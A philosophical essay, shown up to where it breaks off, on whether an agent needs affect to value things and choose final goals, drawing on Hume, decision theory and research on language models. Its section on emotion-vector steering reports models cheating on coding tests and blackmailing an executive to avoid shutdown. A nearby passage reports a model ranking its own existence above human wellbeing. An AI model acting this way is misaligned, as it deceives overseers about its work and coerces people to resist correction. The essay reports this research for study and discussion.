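# Whether an agent needs affect to value things and choose goals

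## What is being asked: affect, goals and values

In philosophy and psychology, affect covers states that present something as good or bad, such as pleasure, pain, moods, emotions and felt desires. People often act on these states, but philosophers have disputed for centuries whether an agent needs them to value things and choose goals. Some argue that a being without affect would have no goals, because nothing would seem to it more worth doing than anything else. Others argue that it could pursue goals, choose between them and judge some things important while feeling nothing.

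Two television characters illustrate the rival predictions. Spock, the science officer in *Star Trek*, disdains emotion and is full of purpose. Kai, an undead assassin in the series *Lexx*, has neither emotions nor purposes. He mostly does as people ask, and does not care whether they ask him to sleep in his freezer or go on a killing spree. pjeby's *Spock’s Dirty Little Secret* (2009), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, compared the two and judged Kai the more accurate picture. pjeby argued that logic can check ideas but cannot generate them. To generate useful ideas, a thinker needs some notion of what "useful" is, which humans get only from emotion. Kant made much the same prediction. In a passage that the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *Sentience and Moral Status*, Kant imagines rational beings who have lost all pleasure and displeasure, and concludes that, however much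 they know, "everything would be the same to them".

In *Emotions*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that a being could lack every emotion and still have desires, hopes and values. He reasons that fear of an animal presupposes a desire to stay safe and a belief that the animal is dangerous, but the desire does not presuppose the fear.

Neither character is a pure example. Chalmers points out that the Vulcans of *Star Trek* presumably feel bodily pleasure and pain, and that they have ordinary emotions which they have learned to control. One reader of pjeby's post objected that Kai follows requests, and follows them in one way rather than another, which takes some preference; an agent with no goals at all would be a rock. pjeby granted that Kai was only an improvement on Spock. Another reader preferred *Star Trek*'s android, Data, who is wary of danger without being afraid of it. None of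 these characters is evidence, because a scriptwriter can give a character whatever combination of traits the plot needs.

The answer affects whether unlike minds can share values and understand each other. If valuing depends on feeling, creatures with different feelings or none may have little reason to arrive at human values. A being that has never felt pain may also be unable to grasp what others mean when they call pain bad.

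### The terms

Peter Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, counts a wide range of states as affective, including pain, tiredness, the pleasure of drinking when thirsty, grief, joy, felt desires and repulsions, and moods such as cheerfulness. All of them have a valence, which is positive or negative. A toothache, for example, has a sensory component, which places the trouble in a particular tooth, and a negative valence, which makes it hurt.

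An emotion is an affective episode about something, usually with bodily changes and a readiness to act. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* uses the standard example of fear of a dog. The frightened person perceives the dog's salivating jaws and ferocious bark as frightening, and the fear is mistaken if the dog turns out to be a shih-tzu. Moods have no particular object, so someone can wake up gloomy about nothing. The current edition (2018) separates the parts of an intense fear: an appraisal of danger, a faster heartbeat, an unpleasant feeling, a facial expression, a tendency to flee and a narrowing of attention. Theorists mostly agree on this list, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, but disagree about which items make the episode an emotion. Some choose the feeling, others the evaluation, and others the push towards action.

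Emotion is therefore narrower than affect, which weakens McGinn's argument as an argument about affect. His Spock, as described, has no fear or love but could still find a hot bath pleasant or have desires that he feels.

Motivation, as defined here, is whatever disposes an agent to act to bring something about, whether or not it involves feeling. A person who drags himself out of bed on a winter morning has a motivation to get up, even if he sincerely says he does not want to. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* treats cases like this as the common-sense objection to the theory that only desire, combined with belief, can motivate.

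Desire usually involves both feeling and motivation, which makes the two hard to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes Nora, who wants tea. Typically, she makes herself a cup. She also finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, her mind keeps returning to it, and having tea seems to her a good idea. According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A rival theory says that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. If Nora lost her pleasure and displeasure but everything else stayed the same, she would still make tea. The action-based theory implies that she would want tea as much as before, while the pleasure-based theory implies that she would not want it at all and that something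 other than desire would lead her to make it.

An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues as a means to something else, as when a woman saves money for a train fare so that she can visit her son. A final goal is one it pursues for its own sake, as she may pursue her son's welfare. A goal can be both, since she may also want him to do well because she sleeps badly when he does not.

Valuing something means treating it as important and as giving reasons for action. Someone who values a friendship keeps evenings free for it, counts the friend's illness as a reason to travel, and is miserable after a quarrel. Philosophers disagree about whether the misery is part of the valuing or only usually accompanies it. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, treats valuing as an attitude that grounds stable dispositions to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways,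 so on her account the feelings are part of valuing. Chalmers thinks that a being that judges its projects important, and lives accordingly, already values them in some sense, even without feeling.

### Felt and functional affect

All of these terms are also ambiguous between felt and functional affect. Felt affect is affect that someone consciously experiences. Functional affect is an internal state that steers attention, learning and choice as affect does, whether or not anyone feels it.

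In Carruthers's account, valence guides both decisions and learning. When making a decision, a person imagines the options (going to the party, staying at home), responds to each imagined scene with some degree of positive or negative valence, and generally takes the option with the highest total, provided it does not conflict with a goal already in place. In learning, valence corrects the value the person attaches to things. If a restaurant turns out better than expected, an error signal raises the value attached to places of that sort, and if it disappoints, the value drops a little. Valence also biases perception and influences which of many competing stimuli get attention and reach consciousness.

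Carruthers argues from valence's role in attention that valence need not be conscious. The valence attached to an unconscious state can cause that state to become conscious, so it must already have been at work beforehand. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he adds an example from physiology. When the gut detects sugar and fat, it sends reward signals to structures deep in the brain, and Carruthers classes these signals as unconscious pleasure. Other philosophers have also denied that pleasure must be a conscious feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, Gilbert Ryle denied that pleasure is ever an episode of conscious experience, and Fred Feldman treats it as an attitude to which feeling is inessential.

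Others think that what affect does cannot be separated from how it feels, at least in emotions. Philosophers readily imagine a creature that sorts colours as people do but has no experience of colour. DeLancey argues in *Emotion and the function of consciousness* (1996) that it is absurd to imagine the same for emotions, because the concept of an emotion already ties the experience to the motivation. Concepts might be wrong about the mechanism, so an argument from them could mislead, though DeLancey also claims inductive support from the science. The argument also does not apply to the gut signals, which are not emotions.

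Recent AI research shows why the distinction is useful. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) considers whether a language model may have developed internal machinery that emulates aspects of human psychology such as emotions. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* describes this research using the term "functional feelings" and reports that these states help the model solve complex problems. This finding concerns functional affect and leaves open whether the model feels anything.

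### Six claims

"Affect is necessary" can mean at least six things, depending on what affect is supposed to be necessary for and in whom.

| Affect is necessary for | In humans as they are | In any possible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a goal | A person without affect would stop working towards ends he already had. | Nothing without affect could act so as to bring about an end. |
| Choosing a final goal | A person without affect could not settle on anything to pursue for its own sake. | No agent without affect could arrive at a final goal of its own, by reasoning or in any other way. |
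| Valuing | A person without affect would cease to treat anything as important. | Nothing without affect could treat anything as important. |

Each claim on the right entails its neighbour on the left, because humans are among the possible agents. The reverse does not hold, so evidence about patients bears directly only on the left-hand column. If people whose brain damage has dulled their emotions also become bad at choosing, that is some reason to think that human choice depends on affect. But the human brain evolved with affect built in, and removing one part may damage the rest, so the patients' difficulties do not show that an agent built differently would need affect. A reader of pjeby's post similarly objected that subtracting emotion from a human brain is hardly a clean test, because the whole architecture depends on its parts working properly.

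A person with no affect at all who went on choosing final goals would refute both claims in that row, including the one on the right. Chalmers knows of no such person. He mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feeling. Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, warns against treating depression or anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, as a complete absence of affect, since these conditions only reduce the capacity for feeling. If such a patient still has goals, the remaining affect may sustain them. Philosophers who want a case without affect have had to imagine one, as Chalmers did with the philosophical Vulcan, a being that consciously perceives, thinks and acts but has no felt affect.

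### Winning by definition

If "affect" means whatever marks one outcome as better than another, all six claims are trivially true, because an agent that chooses must somehow rank its options, and any such ranking would count as affect. Readers of pjeby's post raised this problem. One said a central claim was either false or meaningless, depending on what "emotion" meant. Another asked incredulously whether the chess computer Deep Blue has emotions, since it scores positions and looks for the line of play that leads to the best one. A third asked pjeby to "taboo" the word, meaning to restate the claim without it.

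pjeby answered with a definition that has some content. Emotions, on this account, control the overall state of the body, can be sensed in the body, and do not come from conscious effort; they prepare an animal to act, which a score in a chess program does not. The repair has a price. The post had announced that nobody can have a purpose without an emotion, which reads like a claim about any agent. Under challenge pjeby described the thesis as one about human brains and what they require in order to prioritise their thinking. That is a move from the right-hand column of the table to the left.

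The meaning of "desire" can shift in the same way, though less noticeably. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that philosophers often use the word in a technical sense, for any mental state that motivates, which leads naturally to the view that motivation always requires desire. Philip Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account of this kind, which identifies desire by its role alongside belief rather than by any particular feeling. Smithies holds that to feel a desire is to feel pleasure at the thought of having the thing or displeasure at the thought of going without it. These claims together don't show that every action requires pleasure or displeasure, because the first two use "desire" for a state with a certain role and Smithies uses it for a state with a certain feeling. Carruthers does include pleasure in desire, but he avoids this confusion by distinguishing affective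 desires from goal states.

Spock's defenders can also try to win the argument unfairly by choosing a convenient definition. A reader, Lorne Loxterkamp, put it to McGinn that if Spock has desires and values then he cares about things, and that anyone who cares must be disappointed when things go wrong. McGinn replied that Spock cares only in the sense that he thinks a certain outcome would be good and is disposed to help bring it about. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire summarises, holds that caring about a person includes fear when that person is in danger and relief when the danger passes. Spock cares by McGinn's definition but not by Jaworska's, and so far the two may disagree only about the word "care". Chalmers allows that one could define care as affective, but he thinks that Vulcans more extreme than Spock would still value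 things in some sense.

To make a claim that could turn out false, one has to define affect without mentioning choice or preference, then ask whether an agent without it could still do what affect is supposedly needed for. This is easy enough for humans, since a person might in principle lose Carruthers's valence signals or pjeby's bodily markers, and one can ask what else would go with them. For agents in general, one claim about felt affect is that without conscious pleasure or displeasure, nothing could pursue an end, choose one, or hold anything important. A single unfeeling agent with a goal would refute the part about pursuit, but not the other two.

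Another claim, about functional affect, is that any agent needs signals of good and bad that are distinct from its beliefs and from any explicit ranking of outcomes it has worked out. Someone could accept this and still deny that the signals must be felt. The question about valuing is harder to separate from definitions. Once both sides have stated theirs, the remaining question is whether an agent that judges a friendship important, and acts on that judgement for years without feeling anything, lacks part of what people have when they value a friend, or only the feelings that usually come with it.

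## Pursuing a goal without feeling: control systems, decision theory and artificial agents

### Feedback

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting, say 20 degrees. It switches the boiler on when the room is too cold and off when the room has warmed up. Engineers call this negative feedback, which means that a system measures how far it is from a target state and acts to shrink the difference. If someone opens a window, the boiler runs for longer and the room still ends up near 20 degrees.

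In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow used feedback to treat purpose as a scientific concept. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands are not moving towards a final condition. A cat chasing a mouse also meets it, and the cat predicts the mouse's movement as well, since it runs to where the mouse is about to be.

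This account requires a very simple ordering of outcomes and makes no reference to feeling. For the thermostat, temperatures near 20 degrees rank above those further away, and this ranking is just how the device responds to each.

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out a gap in this account: an animal can pursue something that isn't there. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole is after a mouse, but there is no mouse for its behavior to be related to. To cover such cases, the goal has to be something inside the agent, such as a stored setting or a representation of the state it is trying to reach. A thermostat wired to a broken boiler still has its setting. The agent therefore needs to carry information about its goal, but it still doesn't need to feel anything.

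### From preferences to utilities

The thermostat has one target and one way of reaching it. Most agents have to weigh several outcomes without knowing which one an action will produce. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions for doing this consistently.

Their theory is about lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the usual modern statement, an agent's preferences must meet four conditions:

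- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B for certain.
- Independence: if it prefers one lottery to another, it still does after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

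Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent of this kind chooses as if it assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and always took the lottery with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

Suppose a delivery drone ranks a parcel arriving today above it arriving tomorrow, and arriving tomorrow above being lost. We can assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of the middle outcome then depends on which gamble between the other two the drone treats as equal to it. If the drone is indifferent between certain arrival tomorrow and a gamble with a 90% chance of arrival today and a 10% chance of loss, arrival tomorrow has a utility of 0.9. The drone must now choose between flying over a lake, which is quick but risky, and flying around it.

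| Outcome | Utility | Chance over the lake | Chance round the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives today | 1 | 85% | 20% |
| Arrives tomorrow | 0.9 | 0% | 75% |
| Lost | 0 | 15% | 5% |
| Average utility | | 0.85 | 0.875 |

The drone goes round the lake. The four conditions force this choice, so the averages are more than a convention. Independence allows us to replace "arrives tomorrow" with the gamble that the drone treats as its equal. The 75% chance of arrival tomorrow then becomes a 67.5% chance of arrival today and a 7.5% chance of loss. Adding these to the route's existing chances makes going round the lake equivalent to an 87.5% chance of arrival today and a 12.5% chance of loss. The route across the lake is worse, with an 85% chance of arrival today and a 15% chance of loss.

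If the drone also ranked a lost parcel above one that arrives today, its preferences would be circular and no set of numbers could represent them. So an ordering is necessary here too, and it must be stricter than the thermostat's.

Multiplying every utility in the table by 100 and subtracting 90 gives the three outcomes scores of 10, 0 and −90 but doesn't change the drone's choices. Whether a utility is positive or negative therefore depends on whoever draws up the scale. Valence is different, since a toothache is unpleasant on any scale. So we can't tell from a utility function alone whether an agent is enjoying the better outcome or merely putting up with it.

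It also doesn't show how the agent makes its choices. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, uses the philosopher Chandra Sripada's distinction between values that reflect preferences and values that generate them. The utilities in the table reflect preferences because they summarise what the drone would choose, and the drone may not contain any such numbers. A value that generates preferences would be a quantity inside the agent that causes its choices.

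Someone who thinks affect is necessary can accept all of this and reply that preferring one thing to another is just liking it better. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it takes preferences as given and doesn't explain where they come from. Answering the reply requires an actual system that ranks outcomes without liking any of them.

### Reward signals

Reinforcement learning is a way of building such systems. A program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. For example, a program in a maze might estimate the value of turning left at 0.5, then turn left and receive a reward of 1. If its learning rate is one tenth, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. After many such corrections, it tends to take the turns that lead to the largest total reward. This total orders every possible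 path through the maze. The definition of reward doesn't include feeling, and the program would run identically if its programmers had called the number "score".

A reward signal plays a role similar to the one Carruthers gives valence in learning, where a disappointing dinner lowers the value of restaurants of that sort. It therefore does part of what affect does, but it need not be a state of the agent. Williams notes that when researchers train a language model to get through a maze, the reward comes from outside the model and directly changes its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. Nothing inside the model has to represent the reward. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model still heads for the right squares. So a reward signal is one way to give a system a goal, and the system can pursue that goal without the signal.

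Some researchers see more affect in these systems. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to give machines internal states modelled on emotion, describes iCub robots with battery sensors that move more cautiously as their power runs down, and calls this behaviour "anxiety-like". The comparison is fair as a description of function, since one internal variable makes the robot more cautious across many different actions, and the survey states that what it calls artificial emotion need not be felt. The survey is less convincing when it treats the unexpected insights of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, as a hint of something like satisfaction, because a model can produce surprising text without being satisfied.

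The survey also reports some evidence on whether functional affect is useful. A learning network that stored an emotional tag with each memory scored 51.1% on one dataset and 89.3% on another, compared with 46.1% and 80.0% for a version without the tags. The tags improved performance, but the network could still do the task without them.

### Whether desires are this cheap

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the action-based theory of desire a precise form in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true. The two definitions depend on each other, and together they define belief and desire by dispositions to act, without mentioning feeling.

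Critics object that the theory attributes desires to too many things. A thermostat is disposed to act in ways that would warm the room if its temperature reading were correct, so under the theory it seems to desire a warm room and believe that the room is cold. Most people take this as a sign that the theory is flawed. A related worry is that a mere disposition doesn't give an agent a reason for what it does. Warren Quinn's imaginary Radioman, for example, is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but has no reason to do so.

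Daniel Dennett replies in *True Believers* (1981) by accepting that a thermostat has beliefs and desires, and explaining why this sounds absurd. He holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does, and does so better than simpler descriptions can. We could say that a lectern wants to stay exactly where it is, but this predicts nothing we didn't already know. Attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat adds little more, because a description of its switch predicts everything it does. Little about the thermostat determines what its "belief" is about, either, since the same device would regulate something else if it were connected to a boiler's water tank or a car's accelerator.

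Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that it can be told the room is cold. It learns enough geography to work out that a house in Winnipeg in December will need heating, and it can buy its own fuel. Each addition ties the device's states more firmly to warmth in that particular room and makes it harder to predict what the device will do by describing its switches. Dennett argues that there is no point at which a real desire suddenly appears, and that simple thermostats and people are at opposite ends of one scale.

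That seems a good answer to the charge of absurdity, but it works less well against someone who thinks prediction is the wrong test. Galen Strawson imagined creatures called Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the spot, cannot act at all, and hope passionately for sun. If such creatures are possible, there can be desires without any disposition to act, and these hopes might count as desires because of how they feel. "Desire" may then cover both a disposition to bring something about and a felt attraction to it, which normally go together in humans. Goal pursuit needs only the disposition, which the Weather Watchers lack.

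### Present-day agents

The claim to test is that only something with affect can act to achieve a goal. A thermostat is poor evidence against it, since a critic can deny that a thermostat acts. Modern AI agents are harder to dismiss as counterexamples. Most are language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mainly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. These are the hours a human expert would need, and the model may take far less time. Tasks this long still involve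 dividing a goal into steps, noticing when a step has failed and trying another way. By Dennett's test of prediction, it is better to describe such an agent in terms of goals, because nobody could predict its next command from its billions of weights.

Emotion isn't the only thing that can end an agent's deliberation. According to an article published by the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), a purely rational robot outside a restricted environment would deliberate endlessly, and emotion is what would cut this short. Something must end the search, but a time limit can do it, as it does in a chess program. How emotion ends deliberation in people is a separate question.

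We can be confident that a thermostat feels nothing, but its goal is too trivial to make it a strong counterexample to the view that pursuing goals requires affect. A language model agent pursues substantial goals, but researchers disagree about whether such a system could feel anything, so someone who holds this view can always reply that it must have some affect. That reply is safe from refutation only because it gives no independent way to check for affect. Programs between these extremes are better counterexamples. A chess engine with hand-written scoring rules can sacrifice a piece to force mate six moves later, and hardly anyone thinks it feels pleasure.

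### Language models' preferences

An agent that completes a task on request might have no preferences apart from the request. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have other preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. One was "You receive a pet parrot", and another described AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, using different pairs, and reversed the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to answer "A".

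Models often give different answers to the same question, so the researchers did not fit a single number to each outcome. They gave each one a bell curve of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of a half each, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick the better one about 84% of the time. The better such a model of the choices fits, the more consistent the preferences.

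Larger models had more consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues looked for circles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and they report that some of the values are alarming, including cases where a model ranked its own existence above human wellbeing.

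The data are better evidence that the models' choices are consistent than that the models have values. A model that answers "A" or "B" about an imaginary parrot doesn't have to act on its answer, and might do nothing to get the parrot. The models also learned from text by people whose preferences are fairly consistent, so a model that was only good at predicting a sensible answer would also avoid circular choices. And a format with two permitted answers makes a model choose even when it has no preference, although most such choices should split evenly when the options are presented in both orders. Williams argues, in response to a later study that fitted utilities in the same way, that choice data show that a utility function can summarise what a model reports, but not whether anything like one produces the reports.

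Williams reports a 2026 study by Gilg and colleagues that partly fills the gap. They offered models a choice between tasks and looked for a direction, a pattern of activity across many artificial neurons, whose strength tracked how much the model favoured each task. Artificially strengthening the pattern for a task could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have passed over, so at least one internal quantity can drive choice. Williams notes that the effect appeared in one model, Gemma-3-27B, but not in a larger one, Qwen-3.5-122B. Deleting the pattern also left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so something else must at least partly determine them.

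### Emotion representations and choice

The same technique can test whether representations of emotion affect what a model chooses. In Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, researchers had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity for each set of stories and subtracted the average across emotions, which left a characteristic pattern, or vector, for each emotion. They could then add a vector to the model's activity as it worked, which is known as steering.

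To test whether the emotion vectors influence preferences, the researchers had the model choose between every pair of activities from a list of 64. They then gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model preferred activities that activated the "blissful" vector and avoided those that activated the "hostile" one. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised its rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points goes from winning half its matchups against an equal rival to winning about 77%. The researchers tested 35 emotion vectors this way, and those that had been associated with higher ratings before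 steering generally raised ratings when added.

Steering changed the model's behaviour as well as its stated preferences. In one coding task, no honest solution could pass the required tests, so the model could either admit this or cheat. Steering from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, while steering towards "calm" reduced it. A model steered towards "desperate" could cheat without any sign of desperation in what it wrote. In another test, the model was acting as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 72% of runs when steered moderately towards "desperate", and in none when steered equally strongly towards "calm".

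Altering the representations changed the model's choices, but it is less clear whether they amount to functional affect, because a state can influence choice without doing so in the way affect does. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, and the researchers concluded that positive or negative valence alone does not explain that behaviour. The vectors are also not specific to the model's own situation, since the same ones activate for the emotions of the user and of characters in a story. They follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a grieving person stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Anthropic's researchers say their methods may have missed persistent states or states specific to the assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions in two smaller open models,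 with correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 with human ratings, so the division is probably not peculiar to one company's model. A model could learn to represent the division well from human writing and still have no pleasant or unpleasant states of its own.

Williams sets a higher standard for functional valence. It should make an agent seek what it finds pleasant and avoid what it finds unpleasant, and sometimes act directly on its own state, as people do when they take a painkiller. Williams discusses an experiment by Ren and colleagues in which language models could end a conversation at any time. The models were more likely to leave the kinds of conversation that they rated as making them less happy. Williams considers this the closest to a proper test, but notes that the strength of the link varied greatly between models. A model might also leave because it judged a conversation inappropriate,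 and training could have taught it to call such conversations sad. None of the three main studies that Williams reviews tested for anything like taking a painkiller.

He also warns against treating every internal measure of success as valence. Han and colleagues trained a small language model in a maze and found an internal pattern that tracked how well it was doing, both in the maze and on maths problems. When they pushed the pattern towards failure, the model's output expressed doubt about its answers and it kept starting again. But a chess player can notice that their position is getting worse without feeling bad about it, so an agent may keep a running estimate of its progress, and act on it, without valence.

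Language models acquired their emotion concepts from human writing, so the presence of those concepts is not evidence that agents in general need functional affect to pursue goals. It would be more informative to remove every such representation and test whether the agent could still pursue a goal, but nobody has reported doing this. The deletion experiment by Gilg and colleagues is a small step in that direction. The ability to choose remained after the deletion, perhaps because other parts of the network did the same job.

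None of these experiments detects feeling. Anthropic's researchers say this about their own results, and the preprint *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) says it about such findings in general.

### Borrowed goals

Another objection accepts that machines pursue goals but denies that the goals are their own. A delivery drone, for example, delivers parcels because a company wants them delivered. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio attributed this lack of goals of their own to machines' invulnerability. Things can go well or badly for living things because they die unless they keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials with sensors throughout, so that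 a robot would have its own condition to protect.

In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated agent built on this idea. They cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who holds that most so-called agentic AI lacks endogenous goals, which arise from a system's own needs. They point out that a language model's survival is unaffected when it invents a false answer. Their agent has three competing needs and "dies" if it fails to meet them. It has no direct access to the state of its body or surroundings, so it uses limited signals to infer which need is most pressing. It then picks a plan and revises it as its confidence rises or falls.

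The paper argues that the needs remain separate. An animal in a burning building that is 8/10 overheated and 8/10 suffocated cannot add these into a total need of 16/20 and lower the total just by cooling down, because it would suffocate. But an agent with needs of its own still has to rank its options to choose an action, and the paper acknowledges in a note that the agent compares plans on a single scale, expected free energy. This roughly measures how far a plan is likely to leave the agent from its preferred states and how uncertain the agent is about the result.

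Solms and colleagues go further and argue that such an agent could plausibly feel. One proposed sign of feeling is that zebrafish return to places where researchers gave them cocaine, though the drug meets no bodily need. They predict that their agent would likewise return to a place that used to signal that a need was about to be met. They base their case on the agent's mechanism instead, since an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor would behave the same way. The agent's estimates of its needs are its own, differ in kind, and compete for priority, and in their view a state with those features is a feeling. That is a large step, because any robot with poor sensors has private estimates that may be wrong, and a hospital's scheduling software ranks needs of different kinds.

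The paper also addresses the objection that its agent's goals came from programmers. It replies that evolution programmed us, and that nobody should expect a mind to arise from no program at all. This is a good answer, but it applies to other artificial agents too. If it doesn't matter that humans got their taste for sugar from natural selection, then, as far as origin goes, it can't matter that a language model got its tendency to be helpful from engineers.

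Dog breeding suggests that an agent's goals can be its own even if it was given them to serve someone else's purposes. Shepherds bred collies to herd because they wanted sheep herded, but a collie that rounds up children in a park is pursuing its own goal. So an artificial agent's goals may not be borrowed just because engineers, unlike evolution, have purposes. The case for calling them borrowed looks stronger if we imagine a neurosurgeon who implants a passion for golf in someone overnight, since many people would say the passion isn't really the patient's. But the surgeon has overridden a person who already had other interests and would have refused, whereas an agent whose first goals come from training had no earlier ones to override.

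A goal's origin may not settle whether the goal is the agent's own. Perhaps it is the agent's own only if the agent's survival depends on how things go. Taken strictly, this condition gets human cases wrong. A hunger striker's goal is as much her own as any goal can be, yet pursuing it threatens her survival. A defender can reply that she could have come to hold such a goal only because she belongs to a kind of creature that has to keep itself alive. That may well be how human goals arise, but it doesn't show that no agent could acquire goals in another way. It also isn't obvious that having needs makes the simulated agent's goals its own, since its designers decided which variables would count as staying alive.

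Requiring an agent to have something at stake is also not the same as requiring it to feel. A bacterium keeps itself alive and swims towards sugar, and few biologists think it feels pleasure. If bacteria feel nothing, a system can have goals of its own, in the sense that matters to Man and Damasio, without felt affect. Zare makes a more modest objection, accepting that language models have a limited functional organisation of emotion but saying that bodily self-regulation, continuity over time and a model of oneself are what would make emotional states belong to an agent and form its character. A machine could lack all three and still work towards a goal.

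The objection has some force when applied to how current agents take up their tasks. A coding agent works for hours to repair a program because someone asked it to, and would have worked as hard on another program for another user. In this respect, it is more like Kai from *Lexx* than Spock. Human employees also do tasks because someone asked them to, and a courier who doesn't care about a parcel is still trying to deliver it. But the courier took the job because of goals that no employer assigned, such as supporting a family.

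## Choosing final goals: can reason do it alone?

A courier who works to support his family can reason about which job pays best, but he may not have been able to reason his way to caring whether his family eats. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason discovers what is true and which actions lead to which results, but never supplies a final goal by itself. If Hume was right, an agent needs something besides reason to choose its final goals, and affect is the obvious candidate.

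### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic. Probable reasoning uses experience to find causes and effects.

Neither demonstrative reasoning, such as arithmetic, nor reasoning about causes motivates anyone on its own. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone to find out what sum will settle the debt, and he wouldn't care about the total if he didn't want to settle it. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we feel drawn to it or averse to it, and this feeling extends to whatever we believe would cause it. By finding these causes, reasoning can redirect an existing impulse. But a traveller who doesn't care where he ends up has no such impulse, so learning that a road goes to Perth won't motivate him to take it.

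Hume concludes that reason alone can never cause an action. He infers that it can't restrain a passion either, because only an opposing impulse could do that and reason alone can't produce one. This is what he means by calling reason "the slave of the passions", where "passions" includes desires as well as emotions.

He also argues that we can't use reason to criticise a final goal. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a passion, Hume claims, represents nothing. A man's anger no more refers to anything than his height does. We can call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it's delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it isn't. Without such a mistake, Hume says, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction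 of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness.

Hume's argument doesn't need the claim that passions represent nothing, which is hard to accept because people are angry at someone about something. A wish for the world's destruction is about the world, but it doesn't describe how the world is, so it can't be false.

The first argument has a more serious gap. People can easily be indifferent to where a road goes. Hume concludes that they can be indifferent to anything reason discovers, because he assumes that reason discovers only relations of ideas and matters of cause and effect. But if there are also truths about what is worth pursuing, and reason can discover them, it isn't obvious that someone could accept one and remain unmoved.

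### Calm passions

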